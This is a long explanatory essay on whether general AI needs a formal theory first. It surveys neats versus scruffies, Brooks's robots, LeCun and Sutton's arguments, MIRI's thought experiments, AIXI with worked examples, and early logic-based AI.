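# Can General Intelligence Be Engineered Without a Formal Theory? The Arguments and the Record of Early Robots and Agents

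## What is being asked, and what counts as formal theory

Since the 1940s, researchers have disagreed about how to build a machine with general intelligence. Some hold that engineers can do it by building, testing and adjusting, even if they cannot explain why the result works. Others hold that someone must first work out mathematically what such a machine is and why it would do what its makers intend. A third group hopes to succeed by experimenting on existing machines and developing partial theories along the way. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "theory" and "needed".

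### The machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A program that can only play chess is not AGI, even if it plays better than anyone alive. The definition does not specify how the machine works.

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over many steps to achieve a goal. A robot that crosses a cluttered room to reach a door is an agent, but a program that labels one photograph and stops is not. By these definitions, an AGI need not be an agent, and an agent can be very simple.

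The makers of a hand-built system specify its behaviour piece by piece in wiring, rules or code, whereas a trained system acquires its behaviour through automatic adjustment on data or experience. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) suggest an exercise that shows the difference: trying to write a function that tells dogs from cats from a picture's pixel values alone. They remark that people invented deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, because such functions are so hard to write. Manning's *What is deep learning?* repeats the usual verdict that hand-crafted rules proved brittle outside narrow domains.

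Engineers still specify much of a trained system, including the network's layout, the data, the measure of success and the rule for adjusting the network. They do not write the final weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network that determine what it does.

### Four things called theory

A formal theory is a mathematical account of a system or problem from which people can derive definite statements. When someone says that AI needs a theory, or that it has none, they may mean any of four things.

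One kind of formal theory defines the problem or its ideal solution. A standard example is decision theory, which defines the best action as the one with the highest expected utility. To find it, an agent would list the possible outcomes of each available action, multiply each outcome's probability by its value, add up the products, and choose the action with the largest total. This procedure is a solution in principle, meaning that it would solve the problem given unlimited computing power. No computer can list every outcome of an action in the real world, so a builder could accept the definition and still have no machine that can carry it out.

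A guarantee is a proof that a particular system will behave in a stated way under stated conditions. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, comes with a limited guarantee. It measures the network's error, called the loss, works out which way the loss slopes, and moves each weight a short step downhill. Suppose there is only one weight, at distance *x* from its best value, and the loss is ½*cx*², a valley whose sides curve more sharply as *c* increases. The slope is then *cx*. With a step size of *s*, the new distance is *x* − *scx*, or (1 − *sc*)*x*. If *c* is below 2/*s*, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and every step brings the weight nearer the bottom. If *c* is above 2/*s*, every step overshoots and lands further up the opposite side. The proof holds for every starting point, but only for valleys of this shape, and the loss of a real network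 is far more complicated. Classical learning theory produced guarantees for whole learning systems, but only simple ones, and Simon and colleagues note that neural networks learn better than those results can guarantee or explain.

A predictive science describes how a class of systems behaves, in measurable quantities, without proving anything about any individual system. Its best-known product so far is the scaling law. Within a family of networks, the loss on fresh examples falls as a power law in the computing power used for training, the amount of data and the network's size. The loss is proportional to *C* raised to a small negative power, −*a*, where *C* is the computing power. If *a* were 0.05, ten times the computing power would multiply the loss by about 0.89, whatever the starting point, so engineers can forecast the loss of a network they have not yet trained. Nobody knows why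 the loss follows a power law or what fixes the exponent. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists observed as regularities and only later derived from deeper principles. They want a "learning mechanics" from which scaling laws could be derived, and they argue that parts of it are beginning to appear.

The last kind is explanation after the fact, which accounts for something engineers have already seen or got working, as thermodynamics did for the steam engine. The valley above gives a more recent example. In 2021 researchers tracked the steepest curvature of a network's loss during training and found that it climbed to about 2/*s*, the value beyond which the simple proof predicts runaway overshooting, then hovered there without any runaway. By 2022 Damian and colleagues had a quantitative explanation, which nobody had needed in order to train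 a network. The swings across the valley push the weights towards flatter ground, which brings the curvature back down.

The same mathematics can serve in more than one of these roles, so people often talk past one another. Economists and some psychologists long used expected utility to predict what people would choose. Abelson (1981), in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, judged it a clear failure for this purpose because experimental subjects overwhelmingly disobeyed it. The failure counts against expected utility as a predictive science of human choice, but not as a definition of the best choice.

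Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, instead sorts theories by their subject. In *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, an article in Communications of the ACM, he asks for a definitional theory of what it means for a system to be intelligent, a design theory of which mechanisms produce intelligence, and a robustness theory of how an intelligent system can operate in a dangerous and open world. He thinks the field has some definitional and design theories but no robustness theory. In the same article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that insight has to come as theorems. He thinks a clear verbal explanation of what an algorithm was seen to do is often the most useful thing. That may well be right, but a verbal explanation is not a formal theory, so anyone who thinks such explanations are enough to engineer general intelligence holds that it can be done without a formal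 theory.

### Needed for what?

Without any theory, a cook can preserve green beans for the winter by boiling them in a sealed jar and, after a few batches, predict well enough how the next one will taste. Experience is a poor guide to safety, though, because the spores of the bacterium that causes botulism survive boiling, the poison may not change the food's look, smell or taste, and most jars will be harmless. Food scientists therefore measure how fast heat kills the spores. At 121 °C, roughly every twelve seconds cuts the number of survivors to a tenth, so about two and a half minutes should leave one spore in a trillion. The cook needs this figure only to make the food safe, and tasting could not check it. It comes from extrapolating a measured regularity far beyond the range of any test.

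The question about AGI divides in the same way, into whether anyone needs a theory to build such a machine, to predict what it will do, and to make it safe. A person can consistently answer no to the first, partly to the second and yes to the third.

The claim that builders need a theory has a strong form, that building will fail without one, and a weak form, that a theory would make building more efficient. Adriano Barra, a theoretical physicist at the University of Salento, describes in Communications of the ACM how designers try some number of neurons in one layer of a network, then guess at the next layer, and keep adjusting until the network works. He calls this grossly inefficient and thinks a theory would save a lot of electricity. He may be right, but since the adjusting ends in a working network, his complaint supports only the weak claim, and the strong one needs other evidence.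 Simon and colleagues, who advocate theory, concede that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

A theory that predicts a system's behaviour well may not show that the system is safe. The learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues propose favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. A forecast of a network's loss is a forecast of its average error over many examples. Nobody can work out from it alone what the network will do on a particular occasion, and the danger may lie in the rare case. Simon and colleagues do list safety among their reasons for wanting a theory. They argue that regulation will probably be necessary, and that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A clear description would help a regulator a good deal,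 but it would not guarantee that the technology is safe.

### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers fought an earlier round of this dispute under the names "neat" and "scruffy". The words reached print in a 1981 paper by Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, who credited them to "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague". Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 4.4*, identifies the colleague as Roger Schank, Abelson's collaborator on programs that processed stories and other everyday language. People in the field soon lost track of the terms' origin. In the newsgroup thread *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?*, Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996) guessed dates from the 1970s to 1987 before someone produced the citation.

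Abelson reported the distinction as one about human affairs in general. Neats want things orderly and predictable, and scruffies take life as it comes. Within AI it became a difference of method. Neats, according to *Pluralizing Logics*, tended to model knowledge in formal logic and aimed at soundness and completeness, which together mean that a system derives everything that follows from its premises and nothing else. Scruffies aimed to get a system working, even if its knowledge was a mess. John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was the typical neat and hoped to reduce intelligent acts to precise axioms. Schank (1996), in *Information Is Surprises*, took the opposite view, that the mind is "a hodge-podge of a range of oddball things" with no neat principles underneath.

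Abelson wanted the two camps to merge but thought it better to start scruffy and tidy up later. He argued that a researcher who starts from what the formalism can handle never gets far beyond it. Anthropologists had once found that a few components, such as sex and generation, exactly described the words for relatives in different societies. They hoped to analyse the rest of culture the same way, but found almost nothing so orderly outside kinship terms and pronouns.

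The scruffy programs also had problems. Many relied on "scripts", stored outlines of familiar events such as a meal in a restaurant. Abelson admitted that a prankish programmer could give one of them, called SAM, a script in which the customer ate the bill and handed the food to the cashier, and nothing in the program would detect the error. The researchers knew what made a script sensible, but they had not built that knowledge into the program. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, complained that Schank had never shown his scheme to be more than rules of thumb that happened to work on certain examples.

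An older program of Abelson's supports this. Abelson presented it as a general model of political ideology, with neutral procedures and opinions supplied as data. In the demonstration, the opinions were those of the conservative senator Barry Goldwater. Wardrip-Fruin examined the procedures and found that they contained ideology too. The main routine was set up to dismiss any statement from a disliked source, even one that agreed with the program's own data, and other routines assumed a world of good and bad actors. Entering different opinions could not have turned it into a model of the liberal Adlai Stevenson. The program ran, but it was much less general than it was designed to be. By 1973 Abelson was describing it only as a model of the "true believer".

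The division between neats and scruffies only loosely matches the division between putting theory first and putting building first. Neats built programs, and Schank had elaborate theories about memory, though not formal ones. The two camps were also only loosely tied to particular universities. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, recalled in the thread by Engelson and colleagues that in the 1970s Stanford leaned towards logic and general methods while MIT leaned towards knowledge specific to each task. Yet Schank had come to Yale from Stanford, and David Marr tried to make vision research neat at MIT.

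Sloman also gave what he called a neat theory of why working intelligent systems must be scruffy. A system with a large store of beliefs cannot feasibly check them all for contradictions, and some will be wrong because it sees only part of a changing world. To act quickly, it must save the results of earlier reasoning, so one mistake leaves many wrong conclusions, which the system can repair only piecemeal as they cause trouble. If this is right, a machine can be scruffy even when the theory that describes it is neat. Sloman saw the same thing in the neural networks of the 1980s, whose designers used neat mathematics but got scruffy behaviour that was hard to understand.

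Trained systems have kept the old labels unsettled. In their 2003 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote of the victory of the neats. By the 2021 edition they had changed their minds, because deep learning depends so heavily on tuning and repeated testing.

The machines discussed below are, in chronological order, Grey Walter's tortoises and Ashby's homeostat (all running by 1949), Shakey (1966 to 1972), Soar (1983), Cyc (1984), Rodney Brooks's robots (from the mid-1980s), and the trained systems of 2026.

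## The case for building first

Researchers who want to build first and theorise later have given different reasons. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that nobody can properly study intelligence apart from the working body it controls. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued from the history of technology, in which he thinks inventions usually come before the theories that explain them. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error, drew on seventy years of AI research. The arguments are partly compatible, but Sutton's, if right, counts against Brooks's own robots.

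### Complete creatures

From late 1984, Brooks's group built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours and ran them in and around the laboratory while people walked about. After about five years of this work, Brooks reported in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that a choice about a robot's sensors, motors, power supply or program, such as which sensor to fit, had large effects on the rest. He concluded that it was "very dangerous" to suppose that anyone could study intelligence in isolation.

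One robot's compass is an example of what he meant. Jonathan Connell, who worked in the group, found that the direction it gave for north varied from place to place in the robot's surroundings. The reading at any one spot was steady, so a theorist who modelled the compass as true north plus a little random noise would have been wrong about this robot. Nobody could have known the reading at a spot without taking that compass, or one like it, to that spot.

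Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, added that people who work in simulated worlds tend to misjudge which problems are hard. With a physical robot there is "no room for cheating", although he conceded in a footnote that a researcher can still simplify the room the robot works in. Once his group had real robots, they found that puzzles that seemed to call for symbolic reasoning seldom came up, while perception and movement, which had looked like details, became major obstacles. If that is typical, someone who starts with the mathematics may well formalise the wrong problem.

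Brooks did not expect biology to supply the theory soon. Biologists had a complete wiring diagram of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, but still did not understand how the circuits controlled the worm's behaviour. Mathematics had not helped much more with chess. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published a theory of games by 1944, but chess has so many legal positions that the theory was hard to apply. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by rules of thumb. The example is less one-sided than Brooks makes it, because their search followed the theory's ideal that each player picks the best available move, but only as far ahead as the computer could manage.

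When critics complained that the new robots lacked theoretical justification, Brooks answered with a comparison to chemistry. After centuries of work in physics and chemistry, he argued, physicists had a fairly complete account of only about the simplest chemical reaction, in which a heavy hydrogen atom replaces one of the two atoms in a hydrogen molecule. He saw no reason why robot builders should produce a uniform theory straight away. He expected many partial theories, and thought broader ones would emerge as researchers gained experience with more experimental systems.

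Brooks even sketched how one of the partial theories might work, using the example of a robot that has to follow a wall. Because the robot cannot measure its distance from the wall exactly, he proposed to define success as keeping each of three sonar readings within a set range. An analyst would consider every arrangement of the surroundings that could produce such readings, work out what the robot would do in each, and check that the next readings must also fall within range. If they always do, each step secures the next, which guarantees that the robot keeps following the wall. The robot itself would never have to reason about uncertainty.

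Brooks wanted guarantees but did not have them for whole robots, and he admitted that he had no tools for predicting how behaviours would conflict when his group combined them. He also thought that human builders could not do entirely without reasoning. Evolution had produced intelligence by generating variants and testing them, but Brooks said that human builders must inevitably proceed in a starkly different way. He wrote that whether his approach would lead all the way to human intelligence was "an empirical question".

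The computer scientist Oren Etzioni accepted much of this argument but not the need for robots. In *Intelligence without Robots* he argued that researchers could study complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments take far less effort. Unlike simulations, these environments are used for other purposes and were not set up to suit the agent. Etzioni's point seems right, and it is consistent with the core of Brooks's argument, which is that parts that work separately may fail together, and someone has to build the whole to find out. That is a reason to test complete systems early, but it does not show that a theorist could contribute nothing before the test.

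### Why theory tends to come late

In 2017, Ali Rahimi, a machine learning researcher, used an award speech at the NIPS conference to liken the field's practice to alchemy. LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that engineering artefacts have almost always come before the theory of them. As examples, he said the lens and the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science.

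He also suggested that this pattern arises because theorists prefer to study simple phenomena and take up complex ones only when they have practical importance. On this view, waiting for the theory of a complicated machine is self-defeating, because few people will work on the theory until the machine exists and matters. The theory of general intelligence that some people want before they build might therefore appear only after somebody else has built a generally intelligent machine.

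LeCun thought that insisting on theory first had already held the field back. The proofs that gradient descent finds the lowest loss apply to convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl, but a neural network's loss may have many dips. According to LeCun, neural networks worked very well in many situations anyway, but researchers abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

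If LeCun is right, AI lost a decade of work on what became its most successful technique because researchers preferred provable methods. His reply does not establish that cause, though. Computers were slow and datasets small then, which would have discouraged people from training large networks regardless of what theorists could prove. LeCun was also one of the researchers whose work the field had neglected, so he was hardly neutral.

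LeCun still valued theory. He had organised workshops to interest mathematicians in deep learning, and he told Rahimi to work on the theory himself instead of complaining that others had not. He wrote that blaming practitioners for the lack of theory was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the limits on its efficiency. He objected to discarding a working method until someone could explain it. Even if all his examples hold, they show only that people managed to build things before a theory explained them, not how well the builders could predict what their inventions would do or keep them from doing harm.

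### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is about what to build. It describes a pattern Sutton saw in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, and it improves, which is satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hold back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from others who apply a general method with far more computing power.

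Sutton's main explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Over a typical research project, the available computing power looks fixed, so adding knowledge seems the only way to improve a program. Suppose expert knowledge improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, a program without that knowledge will reach the same performance on the same budget in under seven years.

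Sutton concedes that the expert program could in principle use the cheaper computing too. In practice, he says, adding knowledge takes time away from using computing power, people become attached to their approach, and the added knowledge complicates a program and makes it harder to scale up. He names learning and search as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get. Search works through possible moves or plans and compares the results.

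Many of the researchers whose methods lost out in Sutton's account were engineers, so his essay is not simply a case for engineering over theory. The chess researchers who were dismayed when a machine relying on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 had spent years building their own programs. Sutton thinks their mistake was to build human understanding of chess into those programs. The same objection applies to Schank's scripts for restaurant meals and to Brooks's robots. Brooks reported in 1990 that programmers still had to craft each behaviour individually. A year later his robots could learn to coordinate behaviours they already had, but he had not succeeded in getting one to learn a new behaviour.

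Sutton is equally critical of theories of the mind, because he considers the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex." He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and to build in methods that let machines discover such things for themselves. On his view, even an elegant formal theory of how people represent space would eventually limit a machine, as other built-in human knowledge does.

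Those methods can have a theory. Sutton's own best-known method, temporal-difference learning, fits in a line of algebra. A chess program keeps an estimate, *V*, of its chance of winning from each position. When play reaches a position with the estimate *W*, the program changes the earlier estimate to *V* + *a*(*W* − *V*), where *a* is a small step size. Say the program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then takes a piece and reaches a position where the estimate is 60%. With *a* at 0.1, it raises the earlier estimate to 51%. The rise from 50% to 60% also reinforces the move that took the piece, long before the game is over, as Sutton explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*. The formula contains nothing specific to chess, and someone could accept the whole essay and still think that AGI requires a formal theory, provided it was a theory of learning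 or search and not of what a mind contains.

The lesson is also a generalisation from history. Sutton told Patel that it was an observation about the past seventy years and need not hold for the next seventy.

### What LeCun and Sutton say now

By 2026 both men disagreed with much of the industry that their arguments had encouraged. They criticize its large language models, which are networks trained to predict text. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that nobody will reach human-level AI just by making such models bigger. He has since left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he acknowledged at a conference that year that language models can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data.

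That complaint is about building the wrong machine, and does not by itself call for theory. LeCun's recent technical work comes closer to doing so. He favours networks that turn each view of a scene into an embedding, a list of numbers, and learn to predict one view's embedding from another's. Such a network can fail by giving every picture the same embedding, which makes its predictions perfect but the embeddings useless. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) compare the usual fixes to Whac-A-Mole. They complain that a lack of theory has led to ad hoc research, and that theorists have mostly justified existing methods while offering too little guidance for new ones.

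Balestriero and LeCun therefore began by asking how the embeddings should be distributed if nobody knows what the network will be used for. Each picture's embedding is a point, and many pictures together form a cloud. Suppose a user fits a simple linear rule to the cloud to sort the pictures into kinds. The rule's uncertainty in each direction is proportional to one divided by the cloud's spread in that direction. For a two-dimensional cloud with a spread of 1 in each direction, these reciprocals add up to 2. If the cloud is stretched so that the spreads are 1.9 and 0.1, the total spread is the same but the reciprocals add up to about 10.5. Balestriero and LeCun used results of this kind to prove that the best cloud is Gaussian, with equal spread in all directions, and they derived a training method that pushes the embeddings towards it.

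The method does without the usual fixes and needs about fifty lines of code. A large network trained with it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, using only a linear rule fitted to its output. Networks of this type were working before the proof, which is consistent with what LeCun wrote in 2017. But the mathematics came before this new method and determined its form, so here theory did more than explain a result after the fact.

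Sutton's dissatisfaction with large language models follows from his essay. Many people cite it in defence of ever larger models, and he agreed with Patel that these use massive computing power. But they also take in a great deal of human knowledge as text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, though this has not happened yet. Patel asked why a system could not start as a language model and then learn from experience, and pointed out that models given the goal of solving mathematical problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas a machine has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it always had been, perhaps because people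 get locked into that approach.

In July 2026 Sutton founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he described current deep learning methods in his announcement as "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas" rather than more tweaks. He presented the company as a path towards understanding intelligence, and said in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "we're trying to figure out the mind".

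Days after the announcement, Sutton gave a talk in Shanghai, which 胡 (2026) covered in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He urged researchers to look for the basic principles of intelligence and let the machine find the details of any particular world. He set out a design called OaK ("options and knowledge"). An OaK agent would set itself problems, learn a skill for bringing about each feature of its situation that matters, and use those skills to plan in large steps. Sutton thinks the design is complete in theory, but he said nobody can build it yet. He is working from a plan towards a machine, the reverse of the order in LeCun's examples.

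## The case for theory first

Someone who puts theory first would say that Sutton is now working in the right order, because builders need to know what program would work given unlimited computing time before they can look for one that is fast enough to use.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the mathematics of AI. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), he proposed a thought experiment in which you have a computer the size of Jupiter, with all the speed and memory you could want. If you still cannot say what program to run on it, you are probably missing some important concepts and are not ready to design a practical one.

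His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that supposedly played chess. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess move does not. Because he thought machines could only carry out such calculations, Poe could not have begun to design one that played.

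Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) supplied what Poe lacked. The computer lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The computer marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, and works backwards. A position with White to move is worth as much to White as the best position White can reach from it. A position with Black to move is worth as much to White as the worst position for White that Black can reach. When the marks get back to the position on the board, the computer can choose the best move.

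Shannon also showed that this program would take too long to run. A player has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ games. A machine that checked one game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. His practical version stops after a few moves and scores each position by counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. It then works backwards from these scores in the same way. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 47 years later, still searched ahead and worked backwards from estimates.

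For Soares, a solution in principle is useful because it supplies the concepts people use to make the practical program, even though nobody runs the solution itself. The history supports him fairly well, with two reservations. First, Shannon describes a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built by 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that ending and needed no theory of the whole game, although those rules were no help with the rest of chess. Second, the perfect program gives little guidance about how to make a practical one, which took half a century. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding computing power to naive brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, including in chess. The gains came from finding ways to search less.

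### The diamond machine

Soares next asked how to program the Jupiter-sized computer to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer has internet access, robotic factories and laboratories. "Diamond" just means carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. He thought nobody could write this program, even if they were given all that computing power.

People did know a brute-force method for another kind of goal. Suppose an indestructible box shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. The computer can treat every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It discards the programs that fail to match past scores and gives the answers the rest predict will score highest. It never has to look inside the programs, because the score comes out as a number.

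A machine meant to produce diamonds receives no number that measures how much diamond exists. The program that best predicts what its cameras will see may represent carbon atoms somewhere, but nothing labels them. Even a correct label could go out of date. If the machine first models matter as atoms and then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, it has to identify diamond again in the new model. A supervisor could supply a number by pressing a button whenever some diamond appears, but then the machine's goal would be button presses.

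Readers of the essay disputed the test itself. Jacob Cannell argued in the comments that imagining unlimited computing power can make a problem conceptually harder, because it tempts the designer to predict the far future in full detail. Another commenter thought the puzzle arose from assuming that the machine has one true model of the world, whereas a machine with limited resources would switch between several models, coarse and fine. Anyone building a general intelligence would have to get such a system working anyway, probably by experiment.

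This objection has held up well. A language model in 2026 can discuss diamond as a gem, a lattice of carbon atoms or a problem in quantum mechanics, without anyone having had to specify how these descriptions fit together. Still, no one has written the program Soares asked for, which would let its designer find the amount of diamond in each predicted future and be sure that the machine chooses based on that amount.

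### AIXI

The sealed-box method is a limited version of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that could learn to do well in any environment a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* introduced AIXI in 2000 by joining two older theories. Decision theory works only for an agent that already knows how probable each outcome is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies those probabilities.

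Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces show what each step ranges over. The agent lives for *m* cycles, numbered from 1, and *k* is the current one. In each cycle the agent takes an action, *a*, and then receives an observation, *o*, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward, *r*.

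The rest is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be running the agent's world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The sum at the far right includes only programs that, given the agent's actions, output exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, followed by the future being considered. (Hutter writes this condition as U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is a general-purpose computer that runs *q*.) Each program contributes a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so every extra bit halves the weight. Hutter credits Epicurus with keeping every explanation that fits, and Ockham with preferring the simple ones.

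The bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each Σ to its left averages over what might happen next, and each max picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. Shannon's backward search has the same structure, but it uses the opponent's strongest reply where AIXI takes an average. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

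To illustrate the formula, suppose an agent has two levers and can make two more pulls before its life ends. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three programs fit everything it has seen.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 4 | 9 on the first pull, then 0 |

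The weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so the agent gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. If it had only one pull left, it would choose the left lever, which yields 4 for certain, because the right one yields about 3.9 on average.

With two pulls left, the agent starts with the right lever. If that pays nothing, only A still fits, and the agent takes 4 from the left lever next. If it pays 9, A is ruled out, B is twice as likely as C, and another pull on the right is worth 6 on average. Before the first result is known, the second pull is therefore worth about 4.9, and the two pulls together are worth about 8.7, compared with 8 for pulling the left lever twice. The agent tries the unfamiliar lever because what it learns can increase its later reward, even though its designer never told it to explore.

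According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. For example, if program A is the true one, an agent that always pulls the left lever collects 8, while AIXI collects only 4.

### Measuring intelligence

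In 2007 Hutter and his former student Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same weighted average as a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum of its expected total rewards in all computable environments, each multiplied by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. In the lever example, ignoring a rescaling of the rewards, an agent that always pulls the left lever earns 8 in each of the three environments and scores 8/8 + 8/16 + 8/32, or 1.75. An agent that always pulls the right lever scores about 1.41. AIXI scores about 1.91, which no agent can exceed because AIXI is defined to maximize this weighted average.

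Hutter complained that AI researchers had come to accept that general intelligence could not be formally defined. The measure of intelligence he developed with Legg is a good answer to that view, because it treats intelligence as a matter of degree and covers learning, planning and exploration without listing them separately. According to Soares, DeepMind's founders named Legg's thesis on the subject as one of four signs that it was time to start work on AGI.

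This may not be the definition a builder needs. Most computable environments are nothing like the one people live in, and a machine could raise its score in environments nobody cares about. Genewein and colleagues mention this criticism and note that narrowing the set of environments requires strong assumptions about which ones matter.

### What AIXI leaves out

AIXI cannot be computed. To apply the formula exactly, the agent would have to know which programs reproduce its history, but some programs run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can identify them all. In his original paper, Hutter called this AIXI's major drawback. He also described a version limited to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps. Its computing time per action grows as *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is roughly 10³⁰¹, far more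 than Shannon's 10¹²⁰ games.

Researchers have run much cruder approximations of AIXI. Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games this way, and he thought a variant of Veness's program might do it. Three years later DeepMind published an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It trained a neural network by reinforcement learning and did not approximate AIXI.

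The theory also places AIXI outside its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The agent's calculations assume that nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions. A robot's computer, however, is part of its environment, and a falling shelf can break it. AIXI also cannot include itself in its hypotheses about the world, because every hypothesis is a computable program and AIXI is not computable. The paper reports both positive and negative results for a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this variant would fail.

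The same limitation keeps AIXI from considering that the world may contain another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) sets out a theory of agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

The choice of programming language can matter a great deal, because it affects the lengths of programs and therefore their starting weights. Jan Leike and Hutter showed this in 2015 by constructing a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that makes the agent almost certain it will never get any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary course of action. The usual view had been that the language hardly matters, since a fixed-length translator can turn one language into another.

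Suppose, in the lever example, that the chosen language has a one-bit program D, in which the left lever pays 4 and touching the right lever stops all payments for good. D has a weight of 1/2, more than twice the combined weight of the other three programs. The agent then pulls only the left lever, however many pulls it has. Every pull pays 4, as D predicts, so the agent never finds out that D is false. AIXI is still optimal by its own weights, but the theory does not specify which weights are sensible, so an engineer would have to decide that.

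Researchers have also continued to work on how to define the agent's goals. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions. These functions still assign values to histories of actions and percepts, so someone who wanted diamonds would have to specify which histories contain them. This is close to the question Soares posed ten years earlier.

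### Logic and its retreat

People had hoped to build from formal theories before AIXI. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which would hold its knowledge as sentences in logic and decide what to do by deduction. People would be able to improve it just by telling it more. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program would be given statements about where he and his car are and what walking and driving accomplish, and would deduce that he should walk to the car and drive.

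Ten years later McCarthy and Patrick Hayes divided the problem of intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and the heuristic part is to find those solutions in a reasonable time. This resembles Soares's distinction between solving a problem in principle and solving it in practice. Hayes later urged researchers to express everyday knowledge of the physical world, such as how liquids behave, in logic before worrying about programs that would use it.

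Drew McDermott of Yale had promoted this effort and co-written a textbook around it, but he gave it up in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). The project made sense only if a large part of thinking is deduction, and he no longer believed that. A doctor who infers a disease from its symptoms, for example, has not deduced it, since other diseases could produce the same symptoms.

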